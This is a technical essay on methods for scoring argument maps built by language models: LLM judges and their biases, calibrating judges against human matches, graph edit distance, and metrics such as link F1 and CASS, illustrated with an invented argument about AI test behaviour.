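Even a perfect inference model would leave some cases open. "They will behave well" entails nothing definite until "they" is specified, so claims need rewriting to stand alone. "Systems from the leading labs know when someone is testing them" matches p only if the reader assumes that the leading labs make the capable models. Maps can also divide claims differently. If one map states p and q in a single node and another uses two nodes, the combined claim entails each part, but neither part entails the whole.

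A less obvious problem is that any two logical truths entail each other. When r already follows from p and q, the conditional "if p and q, then r" is more or less a logical truth. If a mapper adds it as an implicit premise, it would match every other conditional of this kind, whatever its subject.

### A language-model judge for argument summaries

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs in place of a human rater. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing such a judge with the older measures. It studies the task of condensing many arguments on one side of a debate into a few key points, such as "School uniforms reduce bullying". A good set of key points covers the points in a reference set without repetition.

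Four annotators experienced in language processing judged 126 generated summaries from three debate topics. They scored coverage by counting how many reference points the generated points covered, with half marks for partial coverage, and redundancy by counting distinct statements. The correlation between two annotators' scores averaged 0.70 for coverage and 0.72 for redundancy.

Altemeyer and colleagues then tested three kinds of automatic score. The first, soft recall, uses no threshold. It finds the most similar generated point for each reference point and averages the similarities:

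$$\text{soft recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i} f(a_i, b_j)$$

Here the *b*s are the *m* reference points, the *a*s are the generated points, and *f* is any similarity measure. With word overlap as *f*, map M's soft recall against Expert A's map is 0.84, although M contains only three of A's four claims. The missing claim, s, still scores 0.35 because it shares words with a claim in M.

The second kind uses a match scorer, a small model trained on human decisions about whether an argument matches a key point, and counts the reference points with at least one match above a threshold. The third uses GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024, which was given both sets of points and a worked example and returned a count. Altemeyer and colleagues averaged ten runs. The table shows how each score correlated with the annotators' average for coverage, first over all summaries and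 then separately for each side of each debate.

| Score | All together | Within each side |
|---|---|---|
| Soft recall, word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Soft recall, BERTScore | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Soft recall, BLEURT | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Soft recall, entailment (MENLI) | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Match scorer from the BarH system | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Match scorer from the SMatchToPr system | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.80 |

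The judge's scores correlate with the average of the four annotators' scores at 0.77. This is close to the correlation of about 0.79 expected from a fifth annotator who agreed with the four as well as they agreed with each other. The correlation between two annotators is lower, at 0.70, but this doesn't make the judge better than a person, because an average of four people is less noisy than any one of them and so easier to correlate with.

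The last three rows show the best of several settings, chosen on the same data as the correlation, which slightly favors GPT-4o-mini. The effect on its score is small, because its correlation over all summaries stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 at every randomness setting. The SMatchToPr scorer is much more sensitive to its settings. Its correlation was −0.09 at a threshold of 0.40 and 0.54 at 0.75, so anyone using it on new material without retuning the threshold could get a useless result. BLEURT failed even though earlier researchers had recommended it for this task.

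The match scorers do better than the general similarity measures, probably because they were trained on human matching decisions of nearly the same kind. A team with a few thousand matched pairs of claims from argument maps could train such a scorer, which would cost little to run and give the same answer every time.

For argument maps, the judge would need a different prompt. GPT-4o-mini returns only a number, but scoring the links and checking the judge's mistakes both require knowing which claims matched. A better prompt would ask for a verdict on each reference claim and the matching claim, if any, from the model's map.

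### Splitting arguments into facts

Elaraby and Litman (2026) use smaller units in *ARC*. Their measure, Argument Representation Coverage, tests whether a summary preserves the important arguments of a long document. GPT-4o splits each argument into atomic facts, and an entailment check removes any that the argument doesn't support. A judge then compares each remaining fact with the summary and labels it supported, missing or contradicted. An argument's score is the share of its facts labeled supported, and the summary's score is the average of its argument scores.

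In the paper's example, a court upholds a search warrant. The summary covers one of three facts about the issue, one of three facts about the court's reason and everything in the conclusion, so its score is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.56. The separate label for contradictions is useful for maps because a map that includes the negation of a claim p is worse than one that omits p, but plain recall scores them the same.

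Elaraby and Litman compared the scores with the ratings of two legal experts, who had marked 90 summaries of court opinions on a four-point scale. The experts agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.46. Dropping the summaries on which they differed by more than one point left 87 and raised kappa to 0.61. The exclusion makes the average rating more trustworthy but also removes cases any grader would struggle with.

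| Measure | Correlation with the experts' average |
|---|---|
| Argument Representation Coverage, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as judge | 0.64 |
| Argument Representation Coverage, GPT-4o as judge | 0.59 |
| FactScore, another fact-splitting measure, with GPT-4o | 0.55 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.54 |
| Entailment (SummaC, best version) | 0.54 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 |

The differences are small for a sample of 87. A correlation of 0.59 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.44 to 0.71, which includes every other figure in the table. Because all the measures were applied to the same summaries, a paired test could detect smaller differences, but the advantage over counting shared words is modest at best. A stronger reason to split arguments into facts is that it shows what is missing. The choice of judge made a bigger difference. The correlation fell to 0.48 with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model.

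The method would go wrong on conditionals if it were applied to argument maps without changes. Suppose the splitting model turns s into two facts, that a model will behave well in tests whatever its aims and that its good test behaviour is little evidence of its aims. Map M contains r and c, which make both points about capable models. A judge could easily label both facts "supported", and M would get full marks for s, the one premise it lacks. Someone who states a conditional asserts only the connection between its halves, not either half, so the splitting prompt should require conditionals to be kept whole.

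The measure also captures only recall. Map M's claim about the cost of tests would not lower its score, because no fact in the reference concerns it. To measure precision as well, a grader would have to split up the model's claims and check them against the reference map.

Results on summaries may not carry over to maps, because key points are short, explicit and mostly independent, while the claims in a map include implicit premises and often differ from their neighbours by a single qualification. Both studies also checked only the total number of matches. A judge that accepts one wrong match and misses one right one still gets the total right, but in a map both mistakes cause the links attached to those claims to be scored wrongly.

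### Faults of language-model judges, and what to do about them

Most evidence on judges' faults comes from other tasks, such as choosing the better of two answers. These faults probably affect claim matching too, but the size of each effect is uncertain.

A judge's verdict can depend on the order of the items it compares. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped the two answers being compared and counted how often the verdict changed. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%. Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't reveal this problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges, found two that gave nearly identical verdicts on repetition but had severe order bias.

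Whether two claims say the same thing doesn't depend on which comes first, so if swapping them changes the judge's verdict, one of the two verdicts is wrong. The judge should therefore see each pair in both orders. A match should be accepted only if both verdicts agree, and a person should review pairs with conflicting verdicts. If the judge reads whole lists of claims, the order of the lists should be shuffled between runs.

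Judges also favour text from their own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The judges weren't told which model had written each answer, and telling them reduced the bias slightly, so hiding the names does not remove it.

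Strict criteria reduce self-preference bias a little. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the bias was lower for criteria that are easier to verify. Whether two claims mean the same thing is probably easier to verify than which answer is better, but a judge may still read a vague claim generously when the phrasing is its own. Ajjour and colleagues avoided language-model judges partly because using one conflicts with the aim of comparing models. A less drastic remedy is to use judges from model families that are not being tested, or a panel from several families.

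A panel of similar judges provides little more information than a single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated a correlation of at least 0.94 between the votes of Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 between those of MiniMax judges. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as one independent vote, and five with a correlation of 0.7 carry about as much as 1.3. For the same reason, averaging ten runs of GPT-4o-mini reduces random variation but leaves any consistent mistake in place.

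Leniency is probably the most serious fault in a judge of argument maps, because a judge that accepts near misses will overlook the errors that separate a good map from a plausible one. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges checked feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At those rates, a map that covers 60% of the reference claims would appear to cover about 88%. More recent judges are also too lenient. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a computer task. Their wrong acceptances outnumbered their wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges.

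*Beyond Consensus* found that a minority veto, in which a few votes against an item are enough to reject it, worked better than a majority vote. Correcting the score with a small set of human labels worked better still and cut the largest error to 1.2%. For claim matching, having the judge write out any difference between the two claims before its verdict should also help.

A language model's judgments also depend on the form of the question. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to look for bad items in a set of sentence pairs. A panel that chose the better sentence of each pair agreed with the human verdicts 95% of the time but found only 11% of the bad pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5, found 52% of the bad pairs but agreed with the human verdicts only 83% of the time. Neither format was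 better on both measures, and reporting only the agreement would hide how many bad pairs each one missed. A team should try several prompts on practice pairs, report how much the results vary, and settle on one prompt before grading any test map.

### Calibrating a judge on human matches

Running a judge on argument maps that people have already matched shows how it behaves on such maps. *Reliability without Validity* gives two reasons not to rely on the judge's reputation instead. Some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, and on one benchmark, correcting for chance lowered agreement between judges and people by 34 to 41 percentage points.

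*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true matches it accepts, and specificity is the share of non-matches it rejects. Suppose human raters check 200 reference claims and find that 100 have a match in the model's map. The judge finds a match for 96 of those 100 and, wrongly, for 30 of the other 100, so its sensitivity is 0.96 and its specificity is 0.70.

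Now let the same judge report matches for 70% of the reference claims in a new set of maps. Some of these are false, and the two rates show how many to expect:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.70 + 0.70 - 1}{0.96 + 0.70 - 1} \approx 0.61$$

The corrected recall is 0.61, with a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.71 based on the 300 claims in the new maps. The interval would be wider if errors cluster within maps. The denominator, which is 0.66 here, determines whether the judge is worth using at all. For a judge with a specificity of 0.25, it would be 0.21, so a one-point error in the reported share would become an error of nearly five points in the corrected share.

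Precision needs its own calibration, with the model's claims as the units. Each model may also need separate calibration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting both rates for each model compared, because a large difference between models would make a shared correction misleading. A judge that scores models from its own family more leniently would produce such a difference.

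The calibration maps should resemble the test maps, including in their share of non-matching pairs. Two maps with 30 claims each and 25 true matches have 875 non-matching pairs. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 on single pairs would wrongly accept about 44 of them, more than the 25 true matches. One-to-one assignment removes many of these false matches, so the calibration should test the whole procedure, not only the judge's answers on single pairs.

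Claim pairs that differ by a negation, a changed quantifier or a reversed conditional belong in a separate test set. They are too rare in ordinary maps to affect the overall rates much, and adding them to the main set would make the specificity measured there unrepresentative of ordinary maps. A judge that fails on these pairs shouldn't grade maps, even if its average performance is good.

Calibration corrects a total, but it doesn't show which of the judge's matches are wrong, so people still need to check the doubtful ones before comparing the links. The pairs to check first are those where the judge changed its verdict when the order of the claims changed, and those where judges from different model families disagreed.

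## Graph edit distance over the support structure

A model can find every claim in an essay and still connect them wrongly. Claim scores miss this mistake, so a grader also needs a score for the links.

### F1 over links

The simplest structural score counts matching links. A link in the model's map matches a link in the reference map if both run between the same two matched claims in the same direction. Precision, recall and F1 then work as they do for claims. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) uses this score to compare reasoning graphs recovered from a language model's internal layers with known ones.

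Map N has two links, p → c and k → c. Expert A's map has three, from p, q and s to c. Only p → c appears in both, so N has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.40 against A's map. Expert B's map shares only s → c with A's, so it has a precision of 1/4, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.29. Map M shares no links with A's map and scores 0. Against B's map, M matches three links out of four and scores 0.75, while N scores 0.

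Expert B scores below N because B's map has one extra claim, r. In A's map, p and q point directly to c, but in B's they point to r, so B's map is missing two of A's three links. The next section covers scores that give credit for indirect support.

Link scores on small and large maps also aren't directly comparable. *A Two-Phase Approach Towards Identifying Argument Structure in Natural Language* (Pathak, 2016) tested programs that were given all the claims in 557 arguments and only had to connect them into a tree. A random tree over *n* claims gets 1/*n* of the links right on average. On arguments with three claims, the best program got 63% of links right, against 33% by chance. With ten claims, it got 22%, against 10% by chance.

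Link F1 also does not measure whether premises support a conclusion jointly or independently. A map that gave p, q and s as three independent reasons for c would score 1 against Expert A's map, unless each inference had its own node.

### Counting edits

Graph edit distance scores claims and links together. *New Techniques for Graph Edit Distance Computation* (2019) defines an edit path as a sequence of operations that turns one graph into another. Each operation has a cost, and the distance is the total cost of the cheapest path:

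$$d(G,H) = \min_{\text{paths from } G \text{ to } H} \; \sum_i \text{cost}(e_i)$$

For argument maps, the operations are adding or deleting a claim, adding or deleting a link, and relabelling either one. Relabelling a claim replaces its content but keeps its links. With unit costs, every operation costs 1 and keeping a matched claim unchanged costs 0. Turning map N into Expert A's map takes three edits: relabelling k as s, adding q, and linking q to c.

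A raw count of edits is hard to compare across maps. As *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) points out, one edit on a graph with two nodes is a worse error than two edits on a graph with 20. Researchers therefore divide the distance by some measure of size, but they don't agree on which. Some use the number of nodes and edges in the larger graph. In *From Variance to Invariance*, Huang, Weinig and colleagues (2026) compared economics students' graphs of news stories about inflation, and divided by the sum of the two graphs' distances from an empty graph. If every edit counts as one, this sum is the number of nodes and edges in both graphs combined. They also say that researchers have no established way of measuring agreement between such graphs.

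Computing the distance is hard because the program has to match claims in one map to claims in the other, possibly leaving some unmatched. The maps of Experts A and B, with four and five claims, can be matched in 501 ways. Two maps of ten claims can be matched in about 235 million ways, and two maps of 20 in more than 10²¹. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every input as the graphs grow. Exact programs can rule out most of the possible matchings without trying them, so maps of about ten claims are usually manageable.

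For larger graphs, *An Overview of Distance and Similarity Functions for Structured Data* (2020) describes an approximation based on the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. If an approximation returns a valid edit path that isn't optimal, it overstates the distance and the map's score is too low. *ReasoningLens* (2026) instead sets a time limit and assigns a similarity of 0 to any comparison that exceeds it, so a good map could score 0 just because it is large and slow to compare.

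A grader has usually matched the claims in two argument maps before graph edit distance is computed, which reduces the number of pairings to try. If each map has 30 claims and 25 of them match, fixing those pairs leaves five claims on each side and only 1,546 possible pairings, including those that leave some claims unmatched.

### Reasoning graphs in STREET

Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *STREET*, used edit distance to score a model's reasoning on science questions, maths problems and logic puzzles. The model had to answer each question and produce a graph linking pieces of the question to intermediate steps and then to the answer. For a predicted graph *p* and a reference graph *g*, with *N* for nodes and *E* for edges, the similarity is

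$$\text{sim}(G_p, G_g) = 1 - \frac{d(G_p, G_g)}{\max(|N_p| + |E_p|,\; |N_g| + |E_g|)}$$

Every edit adds 1 to the distance, which a standard software library approximates. If the model's answer is wrong, the similarity is 0 however good the rest of the graph is.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, T5-large, on each task and prompted a version of GPT-3 with up to five examples. The last column for each model shows the average similarity for the questions that model answered correctly. This is the overall average divided by the share of correct answers, since wrong answers add nothing to the average. All figures are percentages.

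| Task | T5 answers correct | T5 similarity | T5, correct answers only | GPT-3 answers correct | GPT-3 similarity | GPT-3, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 93.5 | 44.1 | 47 | 72.9 | 15.1 | 21 |
| SCONE (tracking objects) | 69.6 | 67.0 | 96 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 10.4 | 5.4 | 52 | 34.8 | 16.0 | 46 |
| AQUA-RAT (maths) | 28.7 | 0.9 | 3 | 40.2 | 5.2 | 13 |
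| AR-LSAT (logic) | 28.0 | 0.3 | 1 | 19.0 | 1.1 | 6 |

On GSM8K, GPT-3's similarity to the reference graphs is three times T5's, but only because GPT-3 answered more problems correctly. On the problems each model got right, T5's graphs were slightly closer to the reference. The overall similarity score therefore mostly measures how many answers were correct. The comparison doesn't show that T5 reasoned better, because the two models solved different problems.

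The closest thing an argument map has to an answer is its main conclusion. Giving a map 0 for getting the main conclusion wrong would be harsh when the essay could be read as having either of two main conclusions. Reporting separately whether the model found the main conclusion would show that mistake without hiding the quality of the rest of the map.

The rules for matching steps are rough too. In the maths tasks, two steps match if they contain the same numbers, so "48 / 2 = 24" matches "24 × 2 = 48". In the science and logic tasks, they match if their BLEURT score is above 0.25, and BLEURT did worst of the measures in the test on argument summaries.

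Ribeiro and colleagues also asked experts to write graphs from scratch for 100 questions, given the correct answers. The experts scored far above the models on the science and logic tasks and on AQUA-RAT, but they scored lower on AQUA-RAT and AR-LSAT than on the other tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this mainly to the many valid ways of explaining an answer. The annotators who built the references agreed well on links (kappa 0.79), but for the two maths tasks they were linking steps that were already written. Experts may agree well on how given steps connect and still write different steps, and an argument mapper has to write the steps.

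### Explanation graphs in ExplaGraphs

*ExplaGraphs* (Saha, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) gave models a belief and an argument about it. The model had to classify the argument as supporting or countering the belief and produce a graph explaining why. The nodes are concepts of up to three words and the links are labelled relations, as in "factory farming – has context – necessary". Each statement in these graphs consists of two nodes and the link between them, whereas each node in an argument map is a statement by itself.

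Saha and colleagues compared model-generated graphs with human ones using edit distance and G-BERTScore. The edit distance uses unit costs and is scaled from 0 (identical) to 1. G-BERTScore treats each link and its nodes as a sentence, pairs the links of the two graphs one to one by BERTScore, and reports F1. Unlike link F1, it gives partial credit when the wording differs, but like BERTScore, it handles negation poorly. Later work, such as *MIDGARD* (2024), used both measures with newer language models.

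A graph gets an edit distance of 1 if the stance is wrong or the graph breaks a structural rule, such as containing a loop. The averages include these failures, so the fourth column below estimates the distance for only the graphs that passed both checks. RA-T5 is a fine-tuned T5 model that predicts the stance first, and RE-SP is a system designed to produce graphs that follow the structural rules.

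| Source of graphs | Passed both checks | Edit distance, all | Edit distance, passed only | G-BERTScore | Judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-T5 | 38.7% | 0.71 | 0.25 | 33.6 | 10.5% |
| RE-SP | 62.5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 50.0 | 12.5% |
| People | 91.0% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 71.1 | 80.3% |

The last row treats human graphs as predictions. Saha and colleagues collected two graphs for each test question and must have compared one with the other, since comparing a graph with itself would give a distance of 0. Two people's graphs of the same argument were therefore about a third of the maximum distance apart.

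Over all graphs, edit distance ranks people first, as human judges do. Among the graphs that passed the two checks, RA-T5's are closer to the reference than the human ones, although judges rated at most 27% of RA-T5's correct, compared with at least 80% of the human ones. Most of the apparent agreement between edit distance and human judgement comes from the checks. G-BERTScore shows the same pattern if failed graphs count as 0, with 87 for RA-T5, 80 for RE-SP and 78 for people.

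This comparison isn't quite fair, because RA-T5's graphs may have passed mainly on easy arguments. Another plausible reason for the result is that only about a quarter of RA-T5's graphs contain a concept from outside the text, compared with 78% of the human test graphs. A model that copies phrases from the text stays close to any reference that uses those phrases, while two people who each add an unstated concept will often add different ones. The same would happen with implicit premises in argument maps.

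Saha and colleagues' other automatic check doesn't use the reference graph. A trained classifier reads the belief and the graph and tries to infer the stance. *Explanation Graph Generation via Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) points out that differences in structure between correct graphs therefore don't matter. The classifier's labels matched human ones only 68% of the time.

Edit distance can also disagree with exact link matching. *Similarity-weighted Construction of Contextualized Commonsense Knowledge Graphs for Knowledge-intense Argumentation Tasks* (Plenz, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) compared a method that assembles graphs from a store of known facts with several trained models. The assembly method had a link F1 of 22, against 5 for the best trained model, but its edit distance was slightly worse, at 0.344 against 0.331. Plenz and colleagues say that edit distance and G-BERTScore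 heavily weight graph structure, which the trained models had learned to imitate. This is probably right, but the link scores overstate how well their method works. They built the store of facts from the human graphs, including the test graphs, so it already contained the exact links.

### Recent versions and human judgement

Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, replace the fixed penalty for relabelling a node with cosine distance, so changing a node into a close paraphrase adds almost nothing to the edit distance. They sample 20 chains of reasoning for each question, turn them into graphs and measure how similar the graphs are. Similarity of the final conclusions makes up 40% of the score. That weight would be too high for argument maps, because the main conclusion is usually the easiest part to find and nearly every map would get about 0.4 for it alone.

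Revalor and colleagues found that in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the more alike a model's graphs were, the less its answers depended on the full chain of reasoning, as measured by how early the model settled on an answer. They think that similar graphs can come from a model repeating one flawed shortcut. Easy questions could produce the same correlation, because a model would answer them early and in much the same way each time. Under either explanation, getting the same map from a model 20 times doesn't show that the map is right.

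*ReasoningLens*, by contrast, ignores content and compares only the types of nodes and links. On the invented argument, map M would get a perfect score against Expert B's map because the two have the same shape.

Few researchers seem to have tested edit distance directly against people's judgements of how similar two argument maps are. The closest recent test may be *DiagramEval* (2025), in which two senior machine-learning researchers judged whether pairs of diagrams expressed the same logic. Graph-based scores matched their judgements more closely than CLIPScore did, a common measure that compares images with text. But these were scientific diagrams, and the scores aligned nodes instead of counting edits.

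### The four maps

The table applies the STREET formula to the invented argument, with c always paired with c. Each edit costs 1.

| Comparison | Edits | Nodes plus edges in the larger map | Similarity | Link F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N against A | 3 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Expert B against A | 5 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| M against A | 6 | 9 | 0.33 | 0 |
| M against B | 1 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| N against B | 6 | 9 | 0.33 | 0 |

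Map N skips the text's reasoning, yet it does better than a competent expert's map on both scores. This is because it is small, so there is little to delete, and because relabelling turns the bare conditional k into the premise s in one edit.

With Expert B's map as the reference, M needs only one edit because u is where s should be. M scores 0.89 even though it lacks the premise that its last step depends on, while Expert A's map, which is correct but has one step fewer, scores 0.44.

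Dividing by the combined size of both maps doesn't help. Against A, the similarities become 0.75 for N, 0.69 for Expert B and 0.63 for M, which is the same order in a narrower range.

### Keeping matched claims paired

The five edits between the experts' maps have another fault. Both maps include p, word for word, but the minimum edit path changes B's r into p and deletes B's original p.

| Cheapest path from B to A | Path that keeps matched claims paired |
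|---|---|
| relabel r as p | delete r |
| delete the original p | delete p → r |
| delete the original p's link to r | delete q → r |
| delete q's link to r | delete r → c |
| add q → c | add p → c |
| | add q → c |
| **5 edits** | **6 edits** |

The first path gives a smaller distance because relabelling r keeps its existing link to c. But it misdescribes how the maps differ. Anyone using these edits to explain a score would report that expert B misstated p, which B didn't do. The minimum-distance path from N to B's map has the same fault, since it relabels N's p as r and then adds a new p.

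The remedy is to match the claims first and forbid any edit path that separates a matched pair. This makes the edits meaningful and the computation faster but worsens the ranking. Expert B's score against A falls from 0.44 to 0.33 and M's from 0.33 to 0.22, while N's stays at 0.57 because its minimal edit path already kept p and c in place.

### Changing the costs

With unit costs, very different mistakes add the same amount to the distance. Changing s from a support for c into an attack on it counts as one edit, and so does correcting a small error in the wording of s. A grader can set unequal costs, but has to justify them.

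The relabelling cost is the one that matters in this example. If matched claims stay paired and other edits still cost 1, relabelling has to cost more than about 2.7 before Expert B overtakes N. Graded costs like those of Revalor and colleagues have the opposite effect because they lower the cost of relabelling. With word overlap in place of embeddings and no fixed pairs except c, the similarities to A are 0.62 for N, 0.52 for Expert B and 0.42 for M. Graded costs also encourage false pairings. For example, r shares so many words with q that relabelling one as the other costs only 0.31.

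A stricter option is to ban relabelling, so that correcting a wrong claim means deleting it and its links before adding the right one. Replacing k with s then takes four edits instead of one. N and Expert B are both six edits from A, and M is ten. Dividing M's ten edits by the nine nodes and edges in the larger map would make its similarity negative, so it is better to divide by the combined size of both maps.

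| Relabelling banned, combined size | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Model N | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| The other expert | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Expert B now ranks above both models. But with relabelling banned, the distance is the number of claims and links that appear in only one of the two maps, and the similarity is F1 over claims and links counted together. Once the claims are matched, a team can compute this score directly, without an edit-distance search.

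*An Overview of Distance and Similarity Functions for Structured Data* also describes methods that learn edit costs from examples. For argument maps, the examples would have to be maps that people had ranked by quality, and the team would need to fix the costs before grading any test map. The learned costs might be lower for a harmless extra step such as r, or higher for reversing a link.

They would not be enough to catch M. With Expert B's map as the reference, M still scores 0.78 and Expert A's correct map scores 0.63, because M differs from B's map by one claim and its link, while A's differs by one claim and five links. A cost that depends only on the type of edit cannot reflect the fact that c no longer follows once u has replaced s.

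## Scoring maps that divide the argument more or less finely

Experts A and B make the same argument, A in one step and B in two, yet B's map has a link F1 of only 0.29 and an edit-distance similarity of 0.44 against A's. A fair score should be near 1 when either expert's map is scored against the other's. It should be clearly lower for map M, which lacks s, and map N, which lacks q and s.

Maps can differ in granularity in two ways. One mapper may split a passage into two claims, p and q, where another writes them as a single premise. Or one mapper may add a step that another skips, as Expert B does with r. A score can allow differences in splitting and still penalise an extra step.

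### How far experts agree about steps

*Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (Brena, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of both differences. Two law students mapped US federal tax opinions as trees of rules, analysis and conclusions, including ten opinions that both mapped independently. The researchers then checked how often both students had connected the same two passages.

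The passages were paired in two ways. Under one-to-one pairing, each passage has at most one partner. Under grouping, passages that overlap by at least half of the shorter one form a single unit, so one long passage can match two short ones. The table shows kappa for passages with the same label.

| What counts as a connection | One-to-one pairing | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| A direct link | 0.12 | 0.36 |
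| A path through unstated steps only | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| A path of any length | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Grouping tripled agreement on direct links, and counting paths of any length raised agreement further. The students therefore agreed more about which passages ultimately support which than about the exact steps in between.

The 0.59 probably overstates the two students' agreement, though. The guidelines required every rule and piece of analysis to lead to a conclusion, and nearly every opinion had a single tree. Any such passage that both students included therefore has a path to the conclusion in both maps, even if they disagreed about every step in between. The published rates imply roughly 46 shared paths over the ten opinions, and most of them could be paths of this kind.

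The students agreed least about steps that the court left unsaid. One inserted 11 implicit steps in the ten opinions, and the other inserted 30. Of 63 comparable points in the maps, both students inserted a step at 2 and only one did at 21, which gives a kappa slightly below 0. This comparison covers only whether they inserted a step, not what they wrote in it. If a benchmark marks a model down for omitting r because its expert wrote r out, it is scoring a choice on which these two annotators agreed no better than chance.

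Another option is to decide how finely to divide the text before anyone draws a map. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court judgments, makes this a separate first stage, in which annotators mark no claims or links. If their results differ by more than 15%, the annotators must meet. A benchmark could likewise give the model a text already cut into clauses. But this would remove part of the task and would not determine how many unstated claims, such as r and s, a map should contain.

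### Scoring the division of the text separately

In *The CASS Technique for Evaluating the Performance of Argument Mining*, Duthie, Lawrence and colleagues (2016) made an early attempt to deal with granularity by scoring the division of the text separately. They wanted a common measure because researchers reported agreement in so many ways. They counted 11 papers at a 2015 workshop that reported agreement between annotators, of which three used kappa, three used raw percentages, two used precision and recall, and three used something else.

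CASS stands for Combined Argument Similarity Score. It has four stages.

1. Score the segmentation, meaning how each annotator cut up the text. The segmentation score S is based on the smallest number of edits that turns one set of boundaries into the other, scaled by the size of the text's segmentation. A boundary that is off by one word costs less than a missing boundary.
2. Pair the claims by edit distance and position. Two claims can match only if they share words at the same place in the text. The program takes the closest pair first and continues until no more matches are possible.
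3. Score the relations. For every pair of claims, the program checks whether both annotators linked them. If one annotator has a single premise where the other has two, and both attach this material to the same conclusion, the program counts full agreement.
4. Combine the relation score M with S by taking their harmonic mean.

The rule for merged premises improves on the method of Lenz and colleagues, which gives credit for only one of the parts, but it doesn't settle every case. In an example from Duthie and colleagues, two annotators link the same premise to the same conclusion, but one groups it with two other premises and the other draws it alone. Duthie and colleagues say a scorer can either give no credit or score the link and the grouping separately.

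Their example is a dialogue, so M averages one kappa for support and attack with another for how the speakers' contributions relate. For an essay, M would contain only the support and attack score. In the example M is 0.43 and S is 0.95:

$$\text{CASS} = \frac{2MS}{M+S} = \frac{2 \times 0.43 \times 0.95}{0.43 + 0.95} \approx 0.59$$

Ordinary kappa for the same two maps is 0.44. Duthie and colleagues consider the CASS score of 0.59 fairer because ordinary kappa penalises a slight difference in structure too heavily. But M already allows for differences in segmentation, and at 0.43 it is no higher than ordinary kappa, so the whole rise from 0.44 to 0.59 comes from averaging in S. The same is true when they use F1 in place of kappa. CASS is then 0.74, compared with 0.66 for ordinary F1, but a CASS of 0.74 implies an M of only about 0.61.

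A high S can therefore partly hide poor structure. The harmonic mean of M and S is always less than twice M when both are positive, so a map with no correct links can't get a good score. But an M of 0.20 with an S of 0.95 gives 0.33, a large increase for a map whose links are mostly wrong. A high S can also reverse a ranking. A system with an M of 0.55 and an S of 0.60 gets 0.57, which is below the 0.59 in the example, even though the system's links are considerably better. Reporting M and S side by side avoids both problems.

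CASS also doesn't help with Experts A and B. They cut the text in the same places, so S is 1, and the rule for merged premises doesn't apply because r is a further claim, not a node that combines p and q. If M is link F1 and S is 1 for every map, Expert B's score against A rises from 0.29 to 0.44 and N's rises from 0.40 to 0.57, so Expert B still ranks below N. The position test would also be a problem, because r and s have no position in the text and could never match anything.

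Later benchmarks score the parts separately. Ruosch, Sarasua and Bernstein (2022) repeated the complaint about inconsistent measures and introduced BAM, a benchmark that scores four stages of argument mining: deciding which sentences are argumentative, finding where each claim begins and ends, labelling the claims, and predicting the links. BAM converts every annotation scheme to claims and premises joined by support or attack, so it can apply the same test to systems built for different schemes. Its first version used 40 computer graphics papers and compared five systems. Ruosch, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Benchmark for Argument Mining*, added statistical significance tests for the differences between systems.

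Scoring the stages separately makes it easier to see where a system fails. For example, it shows when a system finds the right boundaries but predicts the wrong links, which a single average could hide. But the conversion to claims and premises changes only the labels, not the number of steps, so a map like Expert B's would still lose points on its links when scored against a map like A's. The simplified labels also fit r badly, because r is the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next.

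### Pairing steps by the premises beneath them

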